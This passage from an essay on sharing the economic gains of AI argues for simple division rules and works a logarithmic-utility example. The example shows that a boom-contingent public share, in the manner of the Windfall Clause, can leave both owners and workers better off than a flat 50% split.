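Shares of half, a twentieth and 52% are easy to remember and check. A court can count shares, but to apply the Nash solution it would have to estimate how much each party fears a future that nobody has seen. Simple numbers also give negotiators an obvious point to agree on, as equal splits did in the experiments. Equal payments to each citizen avoid an argument about whose needs are greater, and match the way democracies count votes. Dividing the gains in proportion to investment attracts the money that companies need, and existing law already protects investors' shares.

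A bargaining analysis can't make these numbers exact, but it can find mistakes in them. One is to choose a flat percentage when the two sides face opposite risks. Suppose AI might bring either a boom or ordinary growth, with equal chances. In a boom, the owners of AI companies get 100 and workers earn only 20. With ordinary growth, the owners get 10 and workers earn 60. Both groups have logarithmic utility, and the last column gives the guaranteed amount that each would find as good as facing the risk:

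| Rule | Owners, workers in a boom | Owners, workers with ordinary growth | Worth to owners, workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public gets 50% in both cases | 50, 70 | 5, 65 | 15.8, 67.5 |
| Public gets 72% in a boom, nothing otherwise | 28, 92 | 10, 60 | 16.7, 74.3 |

Both groups prefer the second rule, although 72% sounds far harsher to owners than 50%. Owners keep all of their 10 when they have least, and workers get the most help when their wages collapse. The advantage almost disappears if owners don't mind risk, as may be true of large investors with money in many industries. The rule also needs a definition of a boom that companies can't manipulate, perhaps one that compares their profits with world output, as the Windfall Clause does.
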